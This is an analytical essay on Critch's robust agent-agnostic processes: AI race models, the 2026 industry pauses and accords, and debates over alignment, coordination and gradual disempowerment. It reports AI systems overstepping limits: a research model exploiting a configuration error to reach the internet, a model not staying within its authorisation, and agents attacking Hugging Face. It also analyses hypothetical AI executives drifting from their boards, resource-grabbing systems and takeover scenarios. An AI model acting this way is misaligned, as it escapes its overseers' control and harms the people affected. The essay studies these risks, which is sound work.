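The simulations also leave out mechanisms that Critch's argument relies on. In "The Crash" nobody replaces a bankrupt firm, so the closing and copying that drove the ten-firm industry can't happen. A real monopolist charging more than three times its costs would usually attract newcomers, who might bring prices down or start another price war. Agents in these experiments also can't lobby for a new rule, sue a rival, merge with it or move to a country with laxer rules, so the experiments test replacing agents only while the rules stay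 fixed.

Experiments can also end too soon to show how a market behaves over time. Cliff simulated markets in which every trader kept adjusting its strategy to make more profit. The mix of strategies stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of interactions and then occasionally shifted, so an experimenter who stopped during a calm stretch would have reported a stable outcome.

Few of the recent simulations have been compared with human behaviour. El and Zou made one such comparison by showing people pairs of product descriptions, one from the untrained Llama and one from the version trained with the variant method, and asking which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent), close to the simulated result. But nobody in the study received a product, whereas a real customer who finds that the case isn't silicone can return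 it and leave a bad review. El and Zou accept that real users who punish invented claims might reduce the harm.

Pierucci and colleagues regard validation as the central problem for these simulations, because language models are opaque and their answers vary from run to run. They want researchers to check simulated patterns against data from systems in use before making strong causal claims. Karten and colleagues expect that real markets, with the differentiated goods and linked demand that their simulation omits, would probably make the failures worse. I think differentiated goods are more likely to reduce them. A customer who prefers one firm's product won't abandon it over a small difference in price, which would give each firm some of the protection that the simulated firms had when customers saw only one of them.

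## Is the race among AI developers such a process?

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch applies the term RAAP to one process in AI development itself. He says that AI companies can race to the bottom on safety standards, since any company that tries to keep its standards falls behind. The same loop, competitive displacement, drove the ten-firm industry. Critch makes the claim about AI companies in one sentence, citing a mathematical model of such a race. He then cites a study of aviation as a reminder that races can also go to the top or the middle.

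### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

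A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number μ sets how much a team's capability matters compared with dropping precautions. When μ is 1, a team that drops every precaution gains as much as it would by going from the least capable team possible to the most capable. When μ is 10, dropping every precaution gains it a tenth as much as that increase in capability would.

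Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth se. But the team has also added ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

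se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en).

The teams take every precaution if μ is at least e × n, the enmity between teams multiplied by the number of teams. When μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. Halving the enmity lowers these chances to zero and 60 per cent.

Teams choose different safety levels when they know more. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. If every team knows every other team's capability, only the top two matter. If the leader's safety level is s and its lead over the runner-up is Δ, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. This is worth doing only if s − Δ is more than s(1 − e), the value the runner-up places on the leader's success. The leader can therefore set its safety at Δ/e without tempting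 the runner-up. When e is 1, this safety level equals Δ.

The formulas give these chances of disaster when e is 1:

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, μ = 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| Five teams, μ = 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 21.9% |

More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is a race in which skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in such a race, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win. The risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But more information doesn't always increase the risk, despite what Armstrong and colleagues call "the curse of too much information". With two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, the risk is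 78 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 67 per cent if both capabilities are known to both teams.

### One careful team

Every team in the model has the same preferences, so swapping one for another changes nothing. Suppose instead that one team always takes every precaution, whatever the others do. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider this case, but their rules are enough to work it out. I keep μ and e at 1 and assume that no team knows its own capability or any other team's.

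With two teams, the careful one does fall behind. Its rival can now win more easily and, if it knows about the commitment, does best by raising its safety from 0.5 to about 0.82. The rival then wins two races in three, but the chance of disaster drops from 50 per cent to 12 per cent, partly because the careful team sometimes wins and partly because the rival is safer too. If the rival doesn't know about the commitment and stays at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 44 per cent.

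With five teams, one careful team makes almost no difference, because the other four still compete with one another. They settle at a safety level of about 0.25, the careful team wins about twice in 10,000 races, and the chance of disaster falls only from 80 to 75 per cent.

Critch needs to show that a company's caution makes no difference to the race, which is a separate claim from the company falling behind. A company can lose ground by being careful and still make the race much safer, provided that it has few rivals and they believe it is being careful. A crowded race looks much more like a RAAP.

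The model has one race with one winner, while real companies release one AI system after another and can watch how the last one did. It also has no regulators who can disqualify a team and no customers who turn down dangerous products. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements between teams as a way out of the equilibrium, but they don't model them.

### Why aircraft makers didn't race to the bottom

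Will Hunt's *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), a report for the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley, is about aviation, an industry with regulators and customers. Hunt interviewed a wide range of experts about how competition had affected the industry's adoption of AI. According to the centre's summary, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, he found limited evidence of a race to the bottom and some evidence of a long, slow race to the top.

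Gupta (2020), summarising the report, says Hunt favours an approach in which companies first use AI where mistakes have minor consequences, such as predicting maintenance, planning routes and supporting decisions, and develop their standards there before using it in flight controls. Gupta also stresses that countries need to accept one another's safety approvals, because trade and travel depend on them.

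Aviation has different rules from the race that Armstrong and colleagues model. An aircraft maker that skips safety work may fail to get its aircraft certified and so have nothing to sell. In the model's terms, precautions raise its score instead of lowering it. The study therefore counts against any general law that competition erodes safety. It is much weaker evidence against Critch, who would expect a different structure to produce a different outcome. Interviews also can't show what the same manufacturers would have done without certification.

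AI companies may have a weaker version of this pull. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes one he says he has used for years. When a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and calls it very strong.

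If he is right, this is a control loop too, in which the signal is lost recruits and the correction is adopting the practice. His evidence is his own recollection, and he names no practice that spread this way. He also concedes that a company is best at raising other companies' standards when it is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, similarly argues that a company racing to the top also gives the others a reason to race.

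### The case for robustness in 2026

The most telling event for Critch's side came in February, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. In the old version, Anthropic pledged to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new one, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

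Anthropic had built its reputation on caution, so it is a reasonable stand-in for a careful team, and under pressure it made its caution conditional. The leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves in much the same way when all teams know each other's capabilities, since its safety depends on the size of its lead.

Rivals also kept entering the race and releasing models. Xiaomi, best known for its phones, said in September that its newest model led other open-weight models (those anyone can download), according to SiliconANGLE. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic and OpenAI were both talking about slowing down. If that count is right, at least one leading company did not slow down.

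Anthropic's own work did not slow down overall either. In November METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development* (2026). METR was still working on its assessment when Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

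### The companies that stopped anyway

In 2026, two leading companies stopped work for safety reasons more than once while their rivals continued. Critch's claim would lead us to expect that no leading company would do this.

In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that it had paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September a research model exploited a configuration error and got limited internet access. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, this time for 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*), and resumed on 1 October. Late in September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests did not reliably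 stay within the limits of its authorisation.

Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It then put off pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead and a quarter of a six-month lead over Chinese developers.

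In addition to the delay, UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others were to follow. Anthropic also began a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable.

Some of these pauses are stronger evidence than others. OpenAI's September pause followed a breach of its own security, and its August pause came a month after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A company that pauses because something has just gone wrong may be protecting itself from lawsuits and regulators, as even a firm with no interest in safety would. Both pauses were also too short for a rival to overtake OpenAI.

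Anthropic's delay is better evidence because, according to Amodei, no incident prompted it. But outsiders can't easily check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before it went public. Smaller research also continued, which makes up for part of the delay.

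Tech Trenches nonetheless believes that Anthropic did delay something, because the company's prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The same prospectus warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", which is the mechanism Critch describes.

So far, investors don't seem to have punished the company for it. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed, according to UA.News, and its shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches. An index provider was adding the shares to its indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy, so the essay may have contributed little to the rise. Still, unlike a firm in the ten-firm industry, a company with that much money can afford to be slower than its rivals for a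 while, though it is unclear for how long.

### Trying to move everyone at once

If a company that holds back alone falls behind, the obvious response is to get all the companies to hold back together. Several people tried to do this in the second half of 2026.

The idea began to circulate in July with an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. By mid-August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, was comparing the industry to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He noted that the comparison was flawed because the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down, so nothing stopped any of them from overtaking.

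In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was for each company to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that the evaluators can check whether the company does what it says. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, though he thought some of these would be legally difficult without government support. The third was to try to coordinate with authoritarian states.

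Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026) records the first replies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that Amodei was right but promised nothing. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied a few days later that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety concerns. So one rival matched the least demanding step, and nobody had yet matched any step that would slow a company down.

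On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to press reports, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Amodei later wrote that it called for steps similar to the first one he had proposed. The accord brought in companies that had not answered his essay, but it is closer to the ten managers' shared wish for checks than to the contract that fines a manager for skipping them.

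On 30 November, Amodei and OpenAI both called for stronger measures. Amodei wanted a US law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, said that the September pause had been a real competitive setback and that they did not know what standards their rivals were following. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. They wanted shared standards to avoid "putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage", as quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*.

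Both companies therefore say that displacement is real, but they also have commercial reasons to say so. In remarks reproduced by Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that such rules would let established companies keep out new competitors. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that a race to spend billions on ever larger models may simply be a poor sales pitch. If slowing down is profitable, a company that does so isn't resisting competitive pressure.

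The race model complicates all of these schemes. Public knowledge of capabilities tends to make the race more dangerous, but knowledge of a rival's precautions made the two-team race much safer. Evaluators who confirm precautions and keep quiet about capabilities would provide the safer kind of knowledge without the more dangerous kind. Anthropic seems to have had a similar worry. McCandlish wrote that the company had redacted much of METR's report, partly because others might learn how to go faster from the details of what was speeding up its research.

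A US law would not bind Chinese developers. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead over China, so a domestic slowdown is unlikely to be enough. He favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and trying very hard to negotiate an international deal. If he is right about the time needed, the race could continue elsewhere even if every US developer obeyed the law.

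### What a real replacement would look like

None of these events replaced the people or companies in the race. Altman and Amodei ran the same companies in November as in January, with the same main rivals. Their circumstances changed, through a large security incident, an accord and quickly improving models. The pauses show that companies have some freedom within the structure, but they don't show what other leaders of the same companies would have done.

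To run the replacement test, a researcher would first have to specify the outcome. "AI keeps getting more capable" stayed true through everything that happened in 2026, but it would probably stay true under almost any change of personnel, and it is not about safety. A better choice is "within two years, a leading company trains a more capable model without a safeguard that it had itself called necessary". The researcher would then look for cases where someone with clearly different views on safety took over a leading company while investors, laws and rivals stayed much the same.

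The race counts as a RAAP if the newcomer's standards drift back to the predecessor's, whether the newcomer began as more or less careful. It does not count if the standards stay different and the more careful company remains among the leaders. If a company keeps its standards and drops out of the race, Critch's prediction about that company would have come true, but the race would count as a RAAP only if the remaining companies were no safer than they would have been without it.

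Such cases are rare. There are only a handful of leading companies, they seldom change hands, and a new chief executive often arrives during a crisis that changes other things too. The 2026 pauses also provide few independent observations. Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, so Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's pauses share a cause, even though no incident at Anthropic prompted the delay.

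One year of events can't settle the question, and the pauses so far were too short to distinguish the two views, since a rich company can stop for a few weeks whether or not the race is a RAAP. The views lead to different predictions when a precaution would delay a company by more than its lead. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its pretraining delay if its security and alignment work isn't good enough by January. Starting pretraining then would be consistent with both views. If Anthropic kept waiting after a rival had clearly overtaken it, that would be the first strong evidence from inside the race against Critch's claim.

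## Could the harm happen if every AI system did what its owner wanted?

Most alignment research is about making an AI system do what its one user or owner wants. Researchers call this single-single alignment, because it involves one system and one person or organisation. If AI companies achieved it for every system, the Production Web could arise only from automated firms that all served their owners faithfully. In 2021, the main dispute in the comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* was whether that could happen.

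Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, thought the stories described ordinary misalignment because the management assistants weren't pursuing the goals of the companies that used them. She didn't see why the stories called for a new kind of technical research. Critch answered that he wanted more research of existing kinds, such as multi-agent reinforcement learning, and asked her which decision in the stories showed that a system was failing its owner.

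Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed with Kosoy and went further. He accepted that competition makes firms produce and invest a great deal, but argued that it doesn't determine what happens to the proceeds. A firm that served its shareholders would automate, join the same web of trades and invest as efficiently as its rivals, and still hand over the profits when the shareholders wanted them. People who trade with one another already make a lot of goods as a means to an end, and most of those goods eventually turn into things somebody wants. Christiano asked Critch to describe the decisions a loyal firm would make as it stopped benefiting people.

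He was most puzzled that the shareholders fare so badly, since loyal systems would work at least as hard to secure oxygen for people as electricity for factories. He also read Critch's remark about the firms' opaque objectives as an explicit statement that the firms are misaligned. Critch accepted the word "misaligned" but would have preferred "imperfectly aligned."

### A board that stops asking

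Critch then gave an example of the decision that Christiano had asked for. A board appoints an automated chief executive and meets with it regularly to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to hold fewer. The system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead because "done is better than perfect". Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement. Critch pointed to antitrust law as one obstacle to such an agreement.

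Nothing in this version disobeys an order, but Christiano still called the system plainly misaligned. He considered it a textbook case of misalignment when a system keeps someone happy with each decision while drifting away from what they really want, and he would expect this from existing machine learning if alignment research made no progress. A system that does good things only while people can check on it is misaligned even if they agreed to check less often.

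Part of this dispute is about what "alignment" means. An aligned executive could be one that does what its board tells it, or one that does what the board would want if its members had time to look. Critch's executive meets only the first standard. Under the second, stricter standard, his example is not a case of single-single alignment, so Kosoy and Christiano are right about this story almost by definition. Critch still has to show that companies will settle for the looser standard.

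He argued for that by treating alignment as a matter of degree. He warned against rounding a number close to 1 up to 1, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. If 0.9999 is the share of the match between system and owner that survives each decision, 99 per cent remains after 100 decisions and 37 per cent after 10,000. A check-in every 100 decisions would keep the match at 99 per cent or better if it fully restored the match each time. But this assumes that small mismatches multiply, and an executive that noticed and corrected its own mistakes would need far fewer check-ins.

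One commenter suggested that the disagreement depended on how hard a check-in is. If a single team can do it in a couple of days, the executive was only slightly misaligned. If it takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, the check-ins are making up for a failure in training. This is a problem for Critch, because a company has little to gain by skipping an easy check-in. His best reply is that a check-in might take little work but a lot of time. Two days of waiting would hurt a company whose rivals close deals in minutes.

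Christiano also saw a tension between the story, in which companies try to solve single-single alignment and fail, and Critch's view that companies would solve it for commercial reasons. Critch answered that companies release a system once it is reliable enough, rather than waiting until it is as reliable as possible. He expected them to settle for whatever reliability kept their own stakeholders competitive, which could be much lower than what human survival requires. Neither thought a comment thread could settle how alignment affects the timing of releases, partly because confidentiality agreements cover much of what companies plan.

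### Loyal systems with rival owners

Kosoy had written in her first comment that even with single-single alignment, systems loyal to different users might interact in a way that leaves everybody worse off than necessary. Critch replied that this was what he meant.

The harm can happen without any misalignment. Suppose 10,000 firms with 50 shareholders each can adopt a process that earns each of the firm's shareholders 2 but does damage of 1 to everybody alive. A shareholder gains 1 on balance from her own firm's process, so a firm that does what its owners want will adopt it. Once all the firms have done so, each person bears damage of 10,000, and each shareholder has gained only 2. Replacing one firm with another that doesn't adopt the process lowers the damage only to 9,999, so the outcome passes the replacement test even though every firm does what its owners want.

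Pollution already works like this, and governments limit it with laws. Christiano thought that coordination among reasonably aligned AI systems would be much like coordination among people, so whatever helps people and institutions cooperate now would also help later. Kosoy went further, arguing that if single-single alignment works, people can ask the first loyal systems to design more cooperative ones, even if those first systems cooperate badly. Another commenter asked why several automated chief executives wouldn't independently warn their boards where things were heading, propose a joint scheme and start negotiating it with other companies.

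Kosoy added that uncooperative systems have an incentive to make themselves cooperative if they see even a small chance that their peers will do the same. Another commenter's example helps test this claim. Two systems each give a weight of 0.9 to human values and 0.1 to control of resources, and each either holds back or takes as many resources as it can. The figures here are invented.

| What the systems do | Human welfare | Control of resources | Scores |
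|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 50 each | 14 each |
| Only one grabs | 5 | 100 for the grabber, 0 for the other | 14.5 and 4.5 |
| Both grab | 0 | 50 each | 5 each |

Each system gains half a point by grabbing, whatever the other does, so both grab. Human welfare falls to zero even though each system gives it nine times the weight of control. The weights are misleading because control is measured on a scale ten times as long as the one for welfare.

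Each system could rewrite itself to hold back if, and only if, the other has made the same change. It would then score 14 instead of 5 if the other has, and lose nothing if the other hasn't. Even if some rewrites are fakes, trusting one loses only half a point, so the change is worthwhile as long as more than about one apparent rewrite in 19 is genuine. On these figures Kosoy is right, and the incentive is strong. The plan does require each system to inspect the other's workings. Critch's research interests include open-source game theory, the study of players who can read one another's source code. Companies that guard their models from rivals would have to open them, or find some way to prove what is inside.

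### What it costs to look after people

Christiano thought any growth advantage for firms that spend nothing on people would be too small to matter "before the end of time", provided single-single alignment turned out to be manageable. In his example, someone who saves 95 per cent when the average person saves 99 per cent loses about half of their share of the world by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

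His own figures suggest a smaller loss. If wealth grows in proportion to the share of income its owner saves, the 95 per cent saver's wealth grows at 95/99 of the economy's rate. After the economy has grown G-fold, the saver keeps G^(−4/99) of their original share. When G is 10,000, the loss is about 31 per cent. The share would halve only after the economy had grown about 28-million-fold.

If "saving" means the part of all wealth, not just of income, that somebody keeps each period, the share falls by about half when the economy grows by 73 per cent per period. Slower growth makes the loss much larger. At 10 per cent a year, a 10,000-fold expansion takes 97 years, and the share falls to 2 per cent of its starting value. The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on whether looking after people uses up a few per cent of each year's income or a few per cent of everything a firm owns.

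The same calculation works for firms. Suppose "unchecked" firms, whose decisions no human supervises, start with a tenth of the economy and grow at 10 per cent a year.

| Yearly growth of checked firms | Years until unchecked firms hold half | Years until they hold nine tenths |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6% | 603 | 1,206 |
| 9% | 241 | 481 |
| 6% | 59 | 119 |
| 2% | 29 | 58 |

The first row roughly matches Christiano's savers if they save out of income. With a gap of 4 percentage points, unchecked firms would have half the economy within a lifetime. If growth were ten times as fast, at 100 and 60 per cent a year, they would have it in under ten years. The dispute therefore depends partly on the size of the gap, which neither man measured.

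In the 59 years it takes unchecked firms to reach half the economy, the checked firms grow to 32 times their original size, so the people they serve could be very rich despite their falling share. The share still matters in war and for things in fixed supply. If buyers get land in proportion to their wealth, people who depend on checked firms would end up with half of it instead of nine tenths, however rich they were. Christiano thought competition was most likely to do harm through insecure property rights, for example in a race to claim space, or through a war between blocs that save at different rates. He also thought that taxes, which move wealth from high savers to low savers, have a far larger effect on who holds wealth than differences in saving rates do, and that war has a larger effect still.

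### Where would the advantage come from?

Critch agreed that supporting humans takes very few resources in the long run, but he worried about an early period in which entities that care only about power quickly outcompete the rest. To show how, he imagined two cultures, A and B, that both have very advanced AI and want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture called A' starts to favour efficient business over those values, too gradually for the leaders of A and B to meet and stop it. A' makes A more productive, for instance through fully automated companies, and A begins to threaten B. By then A's leaders can't suppress A', so B lets a similar subculture grow. The members of A' are willing to risk human existence, but their AI systems do exactly what they want.

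This story answers Kosoy's original objection better than the board story does, since the misaligned parties are people. It does less to explain why A' would be more productive in the first place, which was Christiano's concern. People who value human flourishing can also invest to have more influence later. Critch answered that the easiest way for B to gain influence would often be to invest in A' or copy it, which explains how an existing lead spreads but not where it came from.

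Critch then drew on a suggestion by the writer Wei Dai that groups with uniform values may outcompete mixed groups because they coordinate better. Christiano doubted that this fitted the Production Web, whose firms compete for profit. If the US and China each had a widget industry, an American firm that gave its methods to Chinese firms would lose ground to American firms that sold theirs, so selection would remove the firms that shared freely. He asked for one concrete form of cooperation that would let the producers overwhelm their home countries.

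Critch gave the example of two monopolies that agree to charge each other less. Such a deal can raise both firms' profits. Suppose one monopoly sells a part to another, neither has any other costs, and the number of units customers buy is 12 minus the product's price. If each firm sets its price separately, the part costs 6 and the product 9. Three units sell, and the firms earn 18 and 9. If they agree to price the product at 6, six units sell and they have 36 to divide instead of 27.

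But two firms that cared about their workers and customers could make the same deal, and their customers would also pay less. The example therefore gives an advantage to good negotiators, whether or not they have human values. Critch's argument also needs a claim he made elsewhere in the thread, that bargains over simple goals such as production would succeed while bargains over complicated ones such as protecting human values would fail. That is plausible, because two firms can write a contract for 500 tonnes of steel and verify the delivery, whereas a contract to preserve human values is hard even to draft. It would give production an advantage even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. But Critch's only evidence for the claim was the stories.

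### Would loyal advisers warn the powerful?

Carl Shulman, a co-author of the race model in which teams cut corners to finish first, thought good single-single alignment would prevent the outcomes in the stories, because loyal AI advisers would tell the leaders of powerful states that unregulated AI was likely to kill everybody, including them. By his figures, the US, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced roughly two fifths of the world's output in 2021, and the AI and computing industries were even more concentrated. These states regulate companies and invade small countries for much less serious reasons. They are also few enough to bargain with one another, and rich enough to give up a lot and still stay ahead of everybody else.

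In the Production Web's third version, countries relax their rules to attract automated firms. Shulman replied that no leader would do this if they expected to die as a result, and that the large powers could force small countries to keep their rules too. He compared this to avoiding nuclear war, where each side is protecting itself, and contrasted it with climate policy, which asks governments to spend for the good of strangers. He added that his argument could fail if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before the leading powers could prevent it.

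Leaders may keep racing even when they get good advice. Suppose two leaders are each told, correctly, that continuing to race carries a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. Each values his country's present position at 1, extinction at 0 and life under the rival's dominance at 0.8. Continuing is then worth 0.9 to him and withdrawing alone 0.8, so he continues. A joint halt that keeps both countries' positions is worth 1, so both would agree to one they trusted. Shulman conceded that the US and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks even with loyal advisers, although he thought they probably wouldn't. Critch put the chance that two or more cultures would race to the bottom until humans died out this century at 10 per cent or more, compared with about 3 per cent for a takeover by a single power.

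Another commenter tried to construct a disaster scenario with no reckless leaders or disloyal AI systems. In this variant of Flash War, governments hand most military decisions to AI systems that they wrongly believe are very good at making them. The systems are bad at bargaining. They make hair-trigger threats, tell their governments about them, and persuade the governments in good faith that this is the safest strategy. When something sets off the threats, the war moves too fast for anyone to intervene.

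Shulman found it hard to believe that leaders would irreversibly hand over so much to systems that incompetent, because an AI system powerful enough for the job should not be terrible at forecasting the risk. The commenter replied that leaders might see a system outperform people in many fields and wrongly assume that it was equally good at this one. Competition might lead them to skip the tests that would have shown the difference, and governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. Once a war had started, leaders who could still take back control might fear that doing so would make them lose the war.

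These replies explain the harm by incompetence rather than a failure of single-single alignment, which narrows the answer to this section's question. A system can want what its owner wants and still be wrong about how to get it, and competition for speed leaves less time to discover the error. But this variant requires systems good enough to earn trust and still bad at predicting their own wars. Better forecasting would remove the danger, unless the leaders knowingly took the risk.

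*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* addresses Shulman's condition about small actors. The post expects that if alignment is solved and nobody uses aligned AI to stop others from building equally powerful systems, more and more owners will have AI that can improve itself, until a disaster occurs. Suppose each owner has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of giving an order that ends in catastrophe. With ten owners, the yearly risk is about 1 per cent. With 10,000, catastrophe is nearly certain, and replacing one owner with someone who would never give such an order would barely change the risk. The outcome is agent-agnostic without a control loop, as with the firms that tossed coins. The post's median forecast is that a government takes world-changing power for itself while it can. That might prevent the spread, but it would be a much less comfortable form of control than the treaty Shulman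 had in mind.

### One failure or two?

Rohin Shah summarized the dispute in a draft entry for his *Alignment Newsletter*, which covered the Production Web and a later story by Christiano in which oversight of AI works for a while and then fails. In both stories, AI systems are not aligned with their users and people fail to coordinate. Each failure makes the other more damaging, and Shah thought the stories would not be very plausible if either were removed. Critch agreed.

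Suppose coordination has a 30 per cent chance of failing. Suppose also that alignment fails 60 per cent of the time when coordination fails, because rushed companies cut corners, and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. The scenario requires both failures, so its probability is 18 per cent. If the failures were independent, with the same overall probabilities of 30 and 25 per cent, the probability would be only 7.5 per cent. Shulman linked the two by saying that competition is the main reason anyone would give badly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe.

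Shah thinks Critch's original story could hardly happen if every AI system did what its owner wanted. Critch agrees, so this is the closest to a settled point in their exchange, but it applies only to these stories. A different story might need only one of the two failures.

### Obedient machines and people without leverage

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a possible case in "Gradual Disempowerment". They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to function. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over this work, institutions lose one reason to do what people want, even if no AI system disobeys its owner.

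*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises how the loss would proceed in three areas. In the economy, AI replaces workers and then the people who make economic decisions. In culture, AI-generated content changes which ideas spread and may exploit human weaknesses. In politics, AI runs an effective bureaucratic state in which citizens have no way to take part. Institutions slowly stop serving human interests, and the change becomes practically impossible to reverse.

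Workers can lose power over their government even if every AI system obeys its owner. Suppose a government collects 60 of every 100 in revenue from people's wages. A strike by a quarter of the workforce costs it 15. If AI later does most of the work and its owners pay the taxes, so that wages provide only 5 of every 100, the same strike costs 1.25. The workers have lost most of their leverage, though the laws may be the same.

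This also exposes a gap in the definition of single-single alignment, which covers only people who have a system that serves them. Christiano made a related distinction in 2021, in response to Critch's point that many people feel their employers use them in ways that don't match their values. He called this an important complaint about an economy that serves some people better than others, but he didn't see how it supported a story in which firms fail their own shareholders. He was right about that story, but the harm described in "Gradual Disempowerment" doesn't require shareholders to lose, at least at first.

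*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* quotes an example by the researcher Katja Grace in which an AI system offers Bob a great business in exchange for letting the AI's own values shape the distant future. Both prefer the deal, but it leaves the rest of the world worse off. The harm in this example requires both a misaligned AI and a selfish Bob. With a loyal AI, Bob could still use up resources that he neither owns nor cares about, and the only failure, if any, would be by the legislators who allowed it.

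One reply to "Gradual Disempowerment" is to give everyone a loyal AI adviser or representative. Supporters of AI advice point to COVID-19 vaccine purchases in 2020 and 2021. They say European governments haggled over prices and got doses later, losing $10 or $100 for each dollar they saved. They argue that a credible AI adviser could have warned governments about this loss, and that politicians who feared blame could have cited the advice.

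Critics answer that this would do little for ordinary people. Someone with no expertise and little time would face the legal departments of large companies and governments, which would have better AI systems. Critics also point out that governments have had detailed expert warnings about climate change for decades and still do too little. Shulman's contrast with nuclear war partly answers the second criticism, since leaders act faster when their own lives are at stake. But gradual disempowerment would leave the leaders alive and might make them more powerful, so his argument applies much less to it than to the Production Web.

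### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. He examines Kulveit and colleagues' account alongside one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI build up until society collapses. He argues that in both, feedback only makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks the scenarios extend present trends but assume that people's attitudes won't change.

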